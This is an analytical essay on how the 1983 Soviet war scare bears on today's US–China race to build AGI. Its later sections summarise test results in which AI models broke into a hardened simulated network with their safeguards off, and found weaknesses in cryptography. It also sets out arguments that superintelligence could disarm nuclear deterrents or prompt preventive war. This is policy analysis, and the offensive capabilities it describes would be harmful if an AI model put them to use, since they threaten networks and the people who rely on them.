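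Some of the fear was also much older than Reagan. According to the National Security Archive, nearly all the Soviet officials in the Pentagon's interview project said they had believed the United States was preparing for a first strike. One of their reasons was that satellite photographs showed American missile silos with fairly thin covers, close to one another and to their control centres. Such silos would not survive an attack, so the Soviet high command concluded that the missiles in them were for striking first. At a command exercise in 1972, officers told Soviet leaders that an American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens. A general who was there recalled that Brezhnev trembled when asked to press a button, and wanted to know whether "this is definitely an exercise".

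Carter's presidency is a partial control, because his nuclear doctrine was similar to Reagan's but his public manner was milder. NATO agreed to deploy the Pershing II while he was in office, and Soviet military intelligence read his Directive 59 as a step towards a pre-emptive strike. A war-fighting doctrine and new weapons could therefore alarm Soviet analysts even without Reagan. But Andropov did not order the whole KGB to look for signs of attack until two months after Reagan's inauguration. American weapons had hardly changed by then, which suggests that weapons alone do not explain the order.

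The comparison cannot isolate the effect of Reagan's words because too much else changed at the same time. Reagan planned a larger military budget, and the U.S. Navy and Air Force began probing the Soviet border. The crisis in Poland was getting worse. Andropov was also briefing his officers on a party congress that had just ended, and the KGB had been working on early warning since 1979. In the passage quoted by the National Security Archive, Andropov explained the danger by citing an arms race "on an unprecedented scale" and American and NATO intelligence operations, without mentioning anything Reagan had said.

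In other statements Andropov combined the two kinds of evidence, and by January 1983 he was citing American talk of winning alongside the new missiles. Two months later, in his reply to the shield speech, he dismissed Reagan's peaceful words because of the weapons. Reagan's declaration in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won" had not reassured him either, since the London instruction still followed ten months later. He gave weight to alarming statements but not to soothing ones. This is reasonable for anyone who suspects a surprise attack, because an attacker would also try to sound soothing, but it prevents a leader from ever learning from words that he was wrong.

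### Richard Pipes and the Soviet belief in victory

Some Americans had already drawn a similar inference about the Soviet Union. In July 1977 Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, published "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War" in *Commentary*. That October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *U.S. Defense* (1977), he told a student audience that the Soviets would surpass the Americans in almost every aspect of nuclear arms by 1981 or 1982.

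Pipes had led Team B, a panel that the CIA's director, George Bush, appointed in 1976 to challenge the agency's view of Soviet strategy. One of its members, probably Pipes himself, explained the reasoning in an interview for WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster. He thought the CIA was "mirror imaging", assuming that Russians, like Americans, saw no point in more weapons once they had enough to retaliate. But the Soviet Union had reached parity in 1969 and then built new missiles, including the SS-18, which carried ten warheads, so he concluded that it wanted them for fighting a war. Soviet analysts reasoned the same way about the American MX, which also carried ten.

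Harvard International Review's *Implications of Soviet Strategy* gives a fuller version of the American argument: Soviet doctrine was more believable because Soviet weapons and military exercises were consistent with it. This consistency is weaker evidence than it looks, because an army buys weapons to suit its doctrine and then practises using them, whether the doctrine is for starting a war or for surviving one. A KGB officer with a checklist could make the same mistake about a NATO exercise, taking its consistency with NATO's weapons and doctrine as evidence of a planned attack.

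Reassuring statements did not help either side. Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions* recounts that Brezhnev called nuclear war "unwinnable" and "madness". In 1982 he promised the United Nations that the Soviet Union would not use nuclear weapons first. The Christian Science Monitor's *Deterring Nuclear War 2; The Soviet View* reports that Nikita Khrushchev had earlier declared that war with capitalist states was no longer inevitable, though he still held that socialism would eventually triumph. Pipes gave more weight to Soviet military doctrine than to such statements, and Andropov similarly discounted Reagan's denials.

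Pipes was more careful than his reputation suggests. In 1979 George Kistiakowsky, a chemist and former science adviser to President Eisenhower, wrote in *The New York Review of Books* that Pipes thought the Soviet Union might be planning a war. Pipes replied that he had never suggested it. He thought Soviet leaders did not want a war but believed one might come, expected nuclear weapons to decide it, and were preparing to survive it with the fewest losses and their political system intact. Applied to American leaders, this description would be a fair summary of Directive 13. Three years later, Weinberger made much the same complaint as Pipes about the headline on Halloran's article.

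Pipes therefore inferred less than the KGB did. He inferred a Soviet belief in victory from doctrine and weapons, whereas KGB analysts assumed that a state with decisive superiority might be tempted to attack. Both began with a strong view of the rival's aims. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Pipes, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), Pipes said that the Soviet Union basically strove for "global hegemony". Marshal Akhromeyev remembered thinking in 1983 that the United States was pressing for "world supremacy".

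Hines's interviews after the Cold War provide a check on Pipes's inference. A 1968 Defence Ministry study found that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even by striking first, and in 1981 the General Staff concluded that using nuclear weapons would be catastrophic. Official doctrine still allowed for victory. According to Hines's chronology, the authorities suppressed several studies with unwelcome results, so an American who read only what Soviet officers published would have learned the doctrine but not the doubts about it.

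Pipes was closer to the truth about superiority. General Danilevich admitted to Hines that the Soviet Union had strived for it, "just as the U.S." had. The Soviet military kept pre-emption as an option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. In the early 1980s, Ustinov had a research institute model an attack on American silos with fast, low-flying missiles, and the institute found that it would be ineffective.

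The Soviet Union's heavy missiles were poor evidence of a plan to win a nuclear war. Large land-based missiles were cheaper for the country than submarines, which its geography made hard to deploy. The arms industry also had enough political power to deliver more weapons than the armed forces requested. When some officials proposed cutting the number of missile types, the industry's managers objected that people would lose their jobs.

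| | Pipes on the Soviet Union | Soviet analysts on the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Military writing on fighting and winning | Directive 59 and the leaked Defense Guidance |
| Weapons | SS-18 | MX, Pershing II, exposed silos |
| Denials set aside | Brezhnev's "madness" | Reagan's "cannot be won" |
| Conclusion | Soviet leaders think they could win | The United States may attack once it is far enough ahead |
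| What the inference got right | The drive for superiority, the interest in pre-emption | The aim of prevailing, the pre-emptive options |
| Where it failed | Leaders privately expected catastrophe | No known plan for an unprovoked attack, and a president who dreaded nuclear war |

The two inferences also reinforced each other. According to the Team B member, a White House review came to share the panel's view within a couple of years, and Carter issued Directive 59 because Americans had to "ourselves be prepared to fight this kind of a war". American officials had taken Soviet doctrine literally and written the directive in response, and Soviet military intelligence then read the directive as preparation to strike first.

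Hines found that this exchange had little effect on what the Soviet Union built, because the pressures on its arms industry were mostly internal. This finding weakens one argument made by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which took higher Soviet arms production in 1983 as a sign of real fear.

By 1981 Pipes was himself making alarming statements. He had taken leave from Harvard to become the White House's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, a post that Washington Monthly's *Reagan's Dr. Strange Love* (1981) described as critical. In March, the month of Andropov's first order, Reuters quoted him as saying that Soviet leaders would have to choose between changing their system and "going to war". Time thought that Reuters had simplified the remark. The administration disowned it as "not authorized", though Time judged that Pipes agreed with the administration on most things.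 No document connects his remark with RYAN, but the episode shows how hard it was for anyone in Moscow to tell a policy from one adviser's opinion.

### How Reagan came to ask whether Moscow was afraid

The British heard about RYAN first. According to CrimeReads, Gordievsky carried the February 1983 telegram out of the Soviet embassy in his pocket and handed it to James Spooner, his British case officer. British intelligence had doubted his earlier reports of RYAN. Spooner wondered whether KGB headquarters could be "so out of touch with the real world". RYAN might also have been a deception to make the West slow its arms build-up, and sceptical historians still defend a version of that idea.

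It is uncertain how much of this had reached Reagan by the end of Able Archer 83. According to Jones, Robert McFarlane recalled in 2009 that the Soviet reaction to the exercise was on Reagan's mind during a trip to Asia from 8 to 14 November. But Miles points out that the British did not share Gordievsky's reporting systematically until after he defected in 1985. Reagan also had other reasons to think about nuclear war. In October he had watched *The Day After*, a television film in which Soviet missiles destroy a town in Kansas, and it had left him "greatly depressed".

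Two days after his return, Reagan discussed with George Shultz how to set up "a pipe line outside the bureaucracy" to the Soviets. In his diary on 18 November he proposed to calm their fear of attack "without being in any way soft on them", and he asked what the Soviets had "that anyone would want". Both he and McFarlane were reasoning from what they knew of American intentions. McFarlane found the fear hard to believe, but Reagan thought it was mistaken and wanted to correct it.

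The British part in what followed is much clearer. On 28 May 1984 Hugh Montgomery, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, reminded Shultz that American agencies had reviewed Soviet behaviour "in response to British concerns". That review produced the 1984 estimate, which rejected the idea that Soviet leaders feared an imminent war. When American officials prepared a less secret version for Britain and the other NATO allies, they removed every reference to Able Archer 83 and the Soviet response to it, although the British had been first to report that response.

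On 19 June 1984, CIA director William Casey sent Reagan and his senior advisers a memorandum that drew largely on the same evidence as the estimate, with a different emphasis. He described "a rather stunning array of indicators" of growing Soviet aggressiveness, and thought the Soviet alarm looked genuine because acting on it required sacrifices. The next day Fritz Ermarth, the estimate's main writer, and a colleague sent Casey talking points for retreating from the memorandum. They suggested he say he had not meant to imply any immediate danger of hostile Soviet action.

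Reagan's diary entry about Soviet fear is dated 14 June, five days before Casey's memorandum. He therefore could not have reached his view by weighing Casey's indicators, as Jones's introduction to the documents implies. Reagan still believed, "with some good reason", that the Soviets were plotting against the United States, but he added that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat". The evidence he mentioned was a reply from Konstantin Chernenko, the new Soviet leader, to a letter of his own. He wanted to meet Chernenko and "explore this". Reagan learned more from a letter than from an intelligence estimate, which fits Yarhi-Milo's account of leaders well.

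Reagan was surer in his 1990 memoirs than he had been at the time. He wrote that in the autumn of 1983 he had begun to realize that many Soviet officials feared an American first strike. According to his diary, he was asking in June 1984 whether they did.

### The softer language of 1984

In a televised address on 16 January 1984, Reagan gave the reassurance he had proposed in his diary. He called for serious dialogue, said the two countries had a common interest in avoiding war, and imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple, Jim and Sally. He did not slow the missile deployment, and by the end of 1985 all 108 Pershing IIs were in West Germany.

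In 1984 American rhetoric softened while weapons increased, so the year looks like a natural test of which produced the fear. At first the evidence seems to point to weapons, because Soviet alarm continued. Andrei Gromyko, speaking in Stockholm two days after Reagan's address, accused the administration of thinking in terms of war. The KGB opened its RYAN office in July. In September the KGB's chairman, Viktor Chebrikov, wrote to his officers that the most important thing was "not to miss the real threat of a nuclear strike". The full list of signs to watch for followed in November.

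RYAN is a poor gauge of fear. Kryuchkov had been waiting for decisions on it since before Able Archer, so much of its growth in 1984 came from earlier plans. The officers in its 300 new posts also had reasons to keep finding the work important. Chebrikov's sentence of September 1984 nearly repeated Andropov's of March 1981, which suggests a formula more than a fresh judgement. The reports continued for years after Washington had changed its language and begun negotiating to remove the missiles.

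Not all of Reagan's words in 1984 were gentle. On 11 August he joked into a microphone before a radio broadcast that he had outlawed Russia and that bombing would begin in five minutes. Three days later KGB and East German officers met in East Berlin to discuss the new system for detecting a surprise attack. They had surely planned the meeting before the joke, but the joke gave Soviet officials a reason to distrust Reagan's conciliatory January address. These officials also knew that a president might want to sound peaceful in an election year, whatever he intended.

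Gorbachev's private remarks are better evidence than public Soviet statements, because he was talking to his own officials and not trying to frighten Western voters. In October 1986, while preparing his team for the Reykjavik summit, he called the Pershing IIs "a gun pressed to our temple". He wanted a treaty and was not warning of an imminent attack. But by then Reagan had been speaking more gently for over two years, and the two men had already met in Geneva. Reagan's softer language had helped to restart talks without changing how Soviet leaders saw the missiles.

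Weapons, including those still on order, probably account for most of the long-term Soviet fear of American superiority. Words are more likely to have mattered to the narrower suspicion that Washington might use its advantage, chiefly for Andropov, who had called Reagan unpredictable. Words probably mattered less after Andropov died in February 1984, but his death also makes it impossible to tell whether Reagan's address that January would have changed his mind.

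To be convincing in Fearon's sense, Reagan would have had to offer something that a government planning an attack would not give up, such as a pause in deploying the Pershing II. But a pause would have rewarded the Soviet campaign against the missiles and divided NATO. If the 1984 estimate was right, the top Soviet leaders did not fear an imminent attack, so a pause was not needed to calm such a fear. In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated the Pershing II together with the Soviet SS-20.

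## Talk of winning AGI and how China reads it

American officials and technology executives now talk of winning a race with China to build AGI, and Chinese leaders have to judge, as Soviet leaders did, what that talk reveals about American intentions. This talk is vaguer than Reagan's Directive 13, which concerned nuclear war. Someone who talks about winning AI may mean sales, technical standards or military power, and often does not say which.

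### What Americans have said

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most direct claim about military power. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give its holder a "decisive economic and military advantage". He thought the holder could probably destroy an enemy's nuclear deterrent pre-emptively. He did not propose doing so, but wanted Washington to offer China a deal, including a share of the peaceful benefits, once an American victory was clear. This plan resembles the "checkmate" that Andropov described to Mielke.

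Aschenbrenner was a private citizen, but a government body soon took up the idea of a race. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission, which Congress created in 2000, approved the report unanimously. It proposed long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX Rating" from the defence secretary, which gives a project the highest priority for supplies. The commission did not explain in the recommendation what the United States would do with AGI. But the original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, and the United States dropped two of them on Japan, so a Chinese officer could easily assume a military purpose.

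The commission can only advise. A freelance journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter complained that its call for a "militarized race" rested on "threadbare evidence".

In July 2025, in his foreword to The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump called it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan's introduction, as Asia Times quoted it, predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap "economic and military benefits". The government's web page for the plan, *AI Action Plan*, has almost the same sentence, with "security" in place of "military". A suspicious analyst could find that difference significant, though it may only be an editor's preference.

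Most of the plan concerned energy, data centres, chip factories and deregulation. According to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the plan did not mention AGI. Dean Ball, who worked on it in the White House, told the magazine that most people in the administration thought the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, was "overblown". If he was right, the officials who wrote about dominance did not expect the kind of lead that Aschenbrenner had in mind.

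Trump's own slogan came in September 2026, during a domestic political argument about AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had just called on the industry to slow down. Trump told reporters in Ireland that he wanted to keep America's lead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) adds that he thought winning would help to address the technology's risks. He then wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" on his social network, in a post that also attacked a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, as *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026) recounts. Polls showed that 61 per cent of Americans opposed a new data centre in their community, and congressional elections were approaching.

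On 22 September Trump used the slogan before foreign governments at the United Nations General Assembly, saying that "whoever wins Superintelligence wins" and that the United States led China "by a lot" (Innocent, 2026, *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world*). He compared the technology with the Industrial Revolution and did not mention weapons in that passage. In July he had explained the race to CNBC largely in terms of electricity supply, according to *Trump says US must win AI race* (Prokerala, 2026).

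### Laboratories that want a lasting lead

Some AI companies have been more explicit than Trump about military power. In a January 2025 essay, Amodei argued for limits on chip sales to China. If the limits worked, he wrote, the world would be "unipolar" at least for a time, and the United States and its allies "might take a commanding and long-lasting lead on the global stage", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*. He thought a temporary lead might become durable because AI systems can help build better ones. He also wrote in the essay, reposted as *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that companies in democracies needed better models than Chinese ones "if we want to prevail".

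Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argued that tighter controls could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China, that frontier AI would "shape the future military balance", and that a lead in AI would widen into a lead across all national security technology. It said democracies needed such a lead to obtain "favorable terms with authoritarian states".

These passages contain no threat to attack. Anthropic also wrote that it hoped for peaceful relations and supported safety talks with Chinese experts, although it thought such talks would go best while the United States had a large advantage. But a reader who already feared coercion would find plenty to confirm that fear. Directive 13 also referred to favourable terms, but for ending a war, whereas Anthropic meant terms that a rival would accept without one. In June 2026 Amodei published the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's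 new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described it as presenting AI as a strategic weapon of nation-states. Three months later Amodei was asking the industry to slow down.

| Speaker | What the speaker claimed about markets | What the speaker claimed about military power |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | An economic advantage | A probable ability to destroy a nuclear deterrent |
| The commission, 2024 | Government contracts for AI firms | None stated, but a wartime model and top defence priority |
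| The White House, 2025 | The largest ecosystem sets standards | "Military benefits" |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Worldwide use of American AI | A lead that widens across all military technology |
| Trump, September 2026 | Jobs, investment and growth | None stated |

American companies also have commercial reasons to talk about a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that officials and companies use the contest with China as an argument against regulation. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI asked the White House for lighter rules while warning that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030." Anthropic, by contrast, wants binding audits of advanced models, but it also wants export controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors.

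Talk of winning AI is weak evidence of first-strike intent because governments have so many commercial reasons for it. Suppose a government planning to disarm China has a 95 per cent chance of talking this way, and a government interested only in growth has an 80 per cent chance. An analyst who thought an attack plan 1 per cent likely should raise that estimate to about 1.2 per cent on hearing such talk. The numbers are invented, but the two probabilities will be close as long as those commercial reasons exist. An official repeating Aschenbrenner's claim about nuclear deterrents would be much stronger evidence.

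### What AI systems have done

In 1983 Soviet analysts could observe the missiles. The nearest equivalent today is the test record of AI models, and two results from December 2026 are relevant to military networks and secure communications.

On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and planted no way in, so the models had to do original security research. The newer model did this at a median cost of $168. A model had first beaten the institute's small, weakly defended test network only in April.

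The conditions favoured the attacker because nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. A nuclear command system has staff on watch at all hours, and its operators keep it as far as they can from public networks, so the institute's result does not show that an AI could stop a government from ordering retaliation. But it shows how quickly the skill is spreading from easy targets to difficult ones, and a Chinese planner would have to consider the contractors and support offices around a command system, whose networks are more like a company's.

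Four days later, a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reported that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and withheld their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), the National Security Agency had already urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to those standards. Bloomingbit, a financial news site, relayed a Financial Times report that the work does not break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption.

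Beijing may care more about who learned of the weaknesses first than about the mathematics. The companies told the US government first, so for a time American officials knew of weaknesses in algorithms now in use and the Chinese government presumably did not. Responsible researchers would have done the same, since publishing the methods would help criminals. But a Chinese security service could not tell whether American agencies were only repairing their own networks or also reading other people's messages. Even if the agencies were reading messages, that would be espionage, which governments practise in peacetime without planning to attack.

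The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* reports that Anthropic's model Claude supported American military operations in Iran while the company and the Pentagon were quarrelling over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The quarrel suggests that American laboratories are not simply an arm of the state. Chinese analysts may doubt this, because their own government has spent a decade on "military-civil fusion", a policy of moving civilian technology quickly into the armed forces. They could assume that American companies work the same way and read a company's paper about locking in a lead as government policy. Pipes accused the CIA of the same kind of mistake, mirror imaging, in its analysis of Moscow.

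### Conjectures about submarines and shields

None of these results would let a country carry out a first strike, which would require AI to find hidden weapons or intercept those that survive and are launched in retaliation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects warnings that advanced AI might locate submarines and mobile missile launchers or build a leak-proof missile defence. TIME mentions a third possibility, that the first country to reach AGI could take a rival's nuclear arsenal offline.

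These are all conjectures about systems that do not exist, and specialists disagree about them. James Fearon, a theorist of costly signals, argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. A defender might, for example, use decoys or jamming. Rendall and colleagues note that AGI might make nuclear weapons easier to protect, and that spies might steal any advantage before it mattered. In a paper on AI and international security, OpenAI drew on interviews with senior national security officials and found "deep technical uncertainty", with possible futures so different that they supported incompatible pictures of the security landscape.

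This uncertainty is harder on a frightened state than the dispute over the Pershing II's range was, because Moscow at least knew how many of those missiles NATO planned to deploy. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count and that existing measurements of its capabilities are imprecise. They add that even an unjustified worry about a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. In Ellsberg's terms, a leader who believes a rival will soon be able to find his submarines has a lower threshold for attacking, even if he is wrong.

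### What Chinese officials and analysts have said

Chinese officials mostly object to containment, and the fear of containment is a version of the fear of coercion. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government opposed exclusive groups and technological monopolies that obstruct other countries' development of AI. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang warned at a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. He proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. These statements were partly a bid for support from countries that also lack advanced chips, so Chinese leaders would probably have said much the same even if they felt no fear.

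Chinese companies have expressed the worry more concretely. Executives at leading laboratories have said that a chip shortage will leave China further behind, according to Anthropic. An executive at a large cloud company described the effect of receiving restricted American chips as "huge, really huge". But officials and state media tend to describe the controls as futile, and Anthropic suspects they do this to influence American policy. Anthropic has an interest in showing that the controls work, and the executives had a reason to play down their prospects if they hoped to persuade Washington to sell.

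Other statements come closer to fear of a future first-strike capability. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China urged the major powers not to seek absolute military advantage and warned of miscalculation and damage to the strategic balance. In May 2025, when Trump announced plans for the Golden Dome missile shield, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning accused the United States of being obsessed with its own "absolute security". Andropov had made a similar complaint about Reagan's shield in 1983. But Chinese diplomats had used such phrases about American missile defence for years, so the wording is weak evidence of how strongly they felt at the time.

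There is also some evidence that Chinese experts feared an undetected strike, and it predates the talk of winning AGI. In *Fear of false negatives* (2018), Lora Saalman, a specialist in Chinese military writing, argued that these experts worried less about responding to a false alarm than about missing a real attack by American weapons fast or stealthy enough to evade detection. Fearing that they could miss an attack is different from believing that one is coming.

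The reaction to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows how a new capability can cause alarm by itself. Anthropic considered the model so good at finding and combining software flaws that it released the model only to selected partners. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst quoted by Anthropic wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun". In the quoted passage, the analyst compared weapons and did not discuss American intentions. The model was also useful for defence, helping the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025.

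| Evidence | Fear it mainly expresses | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023; Li Qiang, 2025 | Containment | A bid for other countries' support |
| Chip executives | Containment | Hoped-for changes in American policy |
| Position paper, 2021; Mao Ning, 2025 | A future first-strike capability | Long-standing diplomatic phrases |
| Experts whom Saalman studied | An attack that arrives undetected | Written before the AGI race, about other weapons |
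| Cybersecurity analyst, 2026 | Falling behind | One person, quoted by an American company |

None of these Chinese speakers predicts that the United States will attack once it has AGI. This is limited reassurance, because public Chinese statements could overstate or understate the government's fear, as Soviet ones could have. The best evidence of Soviet fear came from secret orders and closed speeches, which historians could read only because Gordievsky changed sides and East Germany collapsed.

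China's behaviour is partial evidence of how it reads American talk of winning AGI. Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". A government convinced that an American AGI would disarm it would have strong reason to race, unless it thought it had already lost. Anthropic describes a more ambitious China, whose military strategists see "intelligentization", the spread of AI through the armed forces, as the way to catch up with the United States and eventually surpass it. Both accounts can be true, because an army can want AI for drones and targeting while its government doubts that superintelligence is near. But officers who expect AI to decide the military balance are likely to take American talk of a permanent lead seriously.

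### The summits of 2026

Neither the United States nor China has accepted outside limits on advanced AI. Before the UN meeting in September 2026, leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures, but neither government signed the call, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology.

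After Trump and Xi Jinping met that month, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

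US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement, that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had affirmed a narrower point, that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

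The Chinese phrase is diplomatic language and expresses no fear of the United States. It also addresses only one of the dangers that worried Andropov. A promise of human control would help prevent an accident, today's equivalent of the drunken sergeant at the nuclear button who worried him, but a Chinese leader would not learn from it what an American president meant to do with a lead in AI.

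## Whether the 1983 precedent carries over to AGI

Someone who worries about the race to AGI could use the war scare as a warning. The argument has five premises:

1. In the early 1980s Soviet leaders heard Americans talk of superiority and of prevailing in a nuclear war.
2. They saw weapons, built or on order, that could make the talk real.
3. Some of them inferred that the United States might attack.
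4. Their inference raised the danger of war.
5. Present talk of dominance through AGI is alike in the relevant respects.

If all five are true, American talk of winning AGI could lead Chinese leaders to expect an attack and so make war more likely.

Nobody disputes the American talk of superiority or the weapons. Some Soviet officials did think an attack possible, though the KGB began its search before the best-known American statements, and the most senior leaders may have feared coercion more than attack. The weakest historical premise is that inferring an intent to attack raised the danger of war. Soviet aircraft in East Germany stood armed at 30 minutes' notice, and an officer less cautious than Perroots might have recommended an American alert in reply, but there is no evidence that anyone in Moscow considered launching. A careful version of the argument would be that the inference added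 some danger, though how much is unknown.

### The case that a race invites attack

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are also reasons against it. Advocates of a race assume that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. For the advantage to be decisive, the leap in capability has to be too sudden for rivals to keep pace, and it has to defeat nuclear deterrents. If Washington and Beijing both expect such an advantage, an American project threatens the survival of the Chinese state. China then has a reason to stop the project before it succeeds, even if American intentions are peaceful.

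A rival could attack without nuclear weapons, using cyberattacks or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories, and hope that the war stayed limited. Katzke and Futerman think these options make an attack more likely, because they seem less likely to bring full American retaliation. They cite a war game about AI races in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The game is weak evidence, since players in a game about a race may find fighting more natural than a real government would.

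In their view, Washington could race without a serious risk of war only if Chinese leaders did not understand what superintelligence meant, did not know about the project, or expected to win. If they did not understand it, the United States would have no reason to hurry. Keeping the project secret would be nearly impossible, given its power use, supply chains and staff. Chinese leaders would expect to win only in a race so close that neither side had time for safety. Spying could lower the risk of war, because a rival that can steal the results has less need to destroy the laboratory, but it would also erase much of the lead the United States was racing for.

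American talk of superiority makes the AGI project look more threatening. Katzke and Futerman cite Dario Amodei's call for "robust military superiority" as a clear reason for China and Russia to fear for their security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that preventive war is especially plausible if a state will not or cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rivals.

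Rendall and colleagues are more cautious. States have gone to war before to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead, but they doubt that China or the United States would do so now, partly because leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. If a rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves at great speed, however, leaders might become convinced and risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962. The most likely place for such a crisis is Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. AI could make a crisis there worse, because if one side had secretly broken into the other's networks beforehand, both could expect to win.

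Neither paper discusses 1983. The war scare supports one step in their reasoning, because KGB analysts did assume that a state with decisive superiority might attack. But it counts against the next step, because Soviet leaders who expected the United States to gain a first-strike capability did not bomb the factories that made the Pershing II. They built more weapons, campaigned against the missiles and eventually negotiated their removal. Defenders of the argument could reply that the Soviet Union still hoped to keep up, whereas a state losing a race to superintelligence might have no such hope.

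### The case that nuclear deterrence survives

The best replies appear in a RAND Corporation volume, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). In one chapter, James Fearon argues that AGI could end nuclear deterrence only by making a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence possible, and he thinks both unlikely.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time. If it took 1,000 separate steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance that all of them would work would be only 37 per cent. If each step were 99.99 per cent reliable, that chance would rise to 90 per cent, but nobody could rehearse the strike, so planners could not confirm either level of reliability without starting the war. The defender could make the strike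 harder with decoys and random movements. Fearon notes that even a superintelligence could not predict a coin toss made in private. Submarines could also hide in large inland lakes, beyond the reach of enemy navies. An AI that broke into a command system would probably disable it only for a time, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

Fearon also discusses the missile shield that Reagan proposed in 1983. Even a perfect shield would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon, such as smuggling it across a border. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences.

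If Fearon is right, AGI would not give its owner much power to coerce a nuclear state. He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear states to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. The United States has far more wealth and weapons than North Korea and still could not make it give up its nuclear programme. This is a good answer to Andropov's fear of "checkmate", since a weaker nuclear power can refuse to give in.

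But Karl Mueller argues in the same volume that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how near it really is. A Chinese leader who does not know Fearon's argument, or does not believe it, could still be afraid. Fearon himself thinks that a deliberate first strike is unlikely but that mutual fear in an intense crisis is a real danger, much as Schelling described. Some of his countermeasures would also frighten the other side. For example, a government that feared an American shield could restore deterrence by hiding small nuclear devices in American cities, but American officials who found one might well conclude that an attack had begun.

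Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter that a fast and open race could make war less likely. She thinks the danger is a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI or what it intends. If countries reached AGI sooner and could follow one another's progress, they would spend less time guessing. AGI could then help governments forecast how a rival would read a sanction or a blockade.

Kreps's argument depends more on openness than on speed. She assumes that governments can see benchmark results, the scale of training and similar signs of progress, and she concedes that a state seeking an edge may prefer secrecy. The war scare suggests a further difficulty. Soviet planners knew roughly when the Pershing II would arrive and how many NATO planned to deploy, but they could not tell from this what the Americans meant to do with it. The designers of their computer system for judging the danger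 of attack had also built their own suspicion into it. Kreps warns that AI could compound flawed assumptions if governments treat its output as neutral truth.

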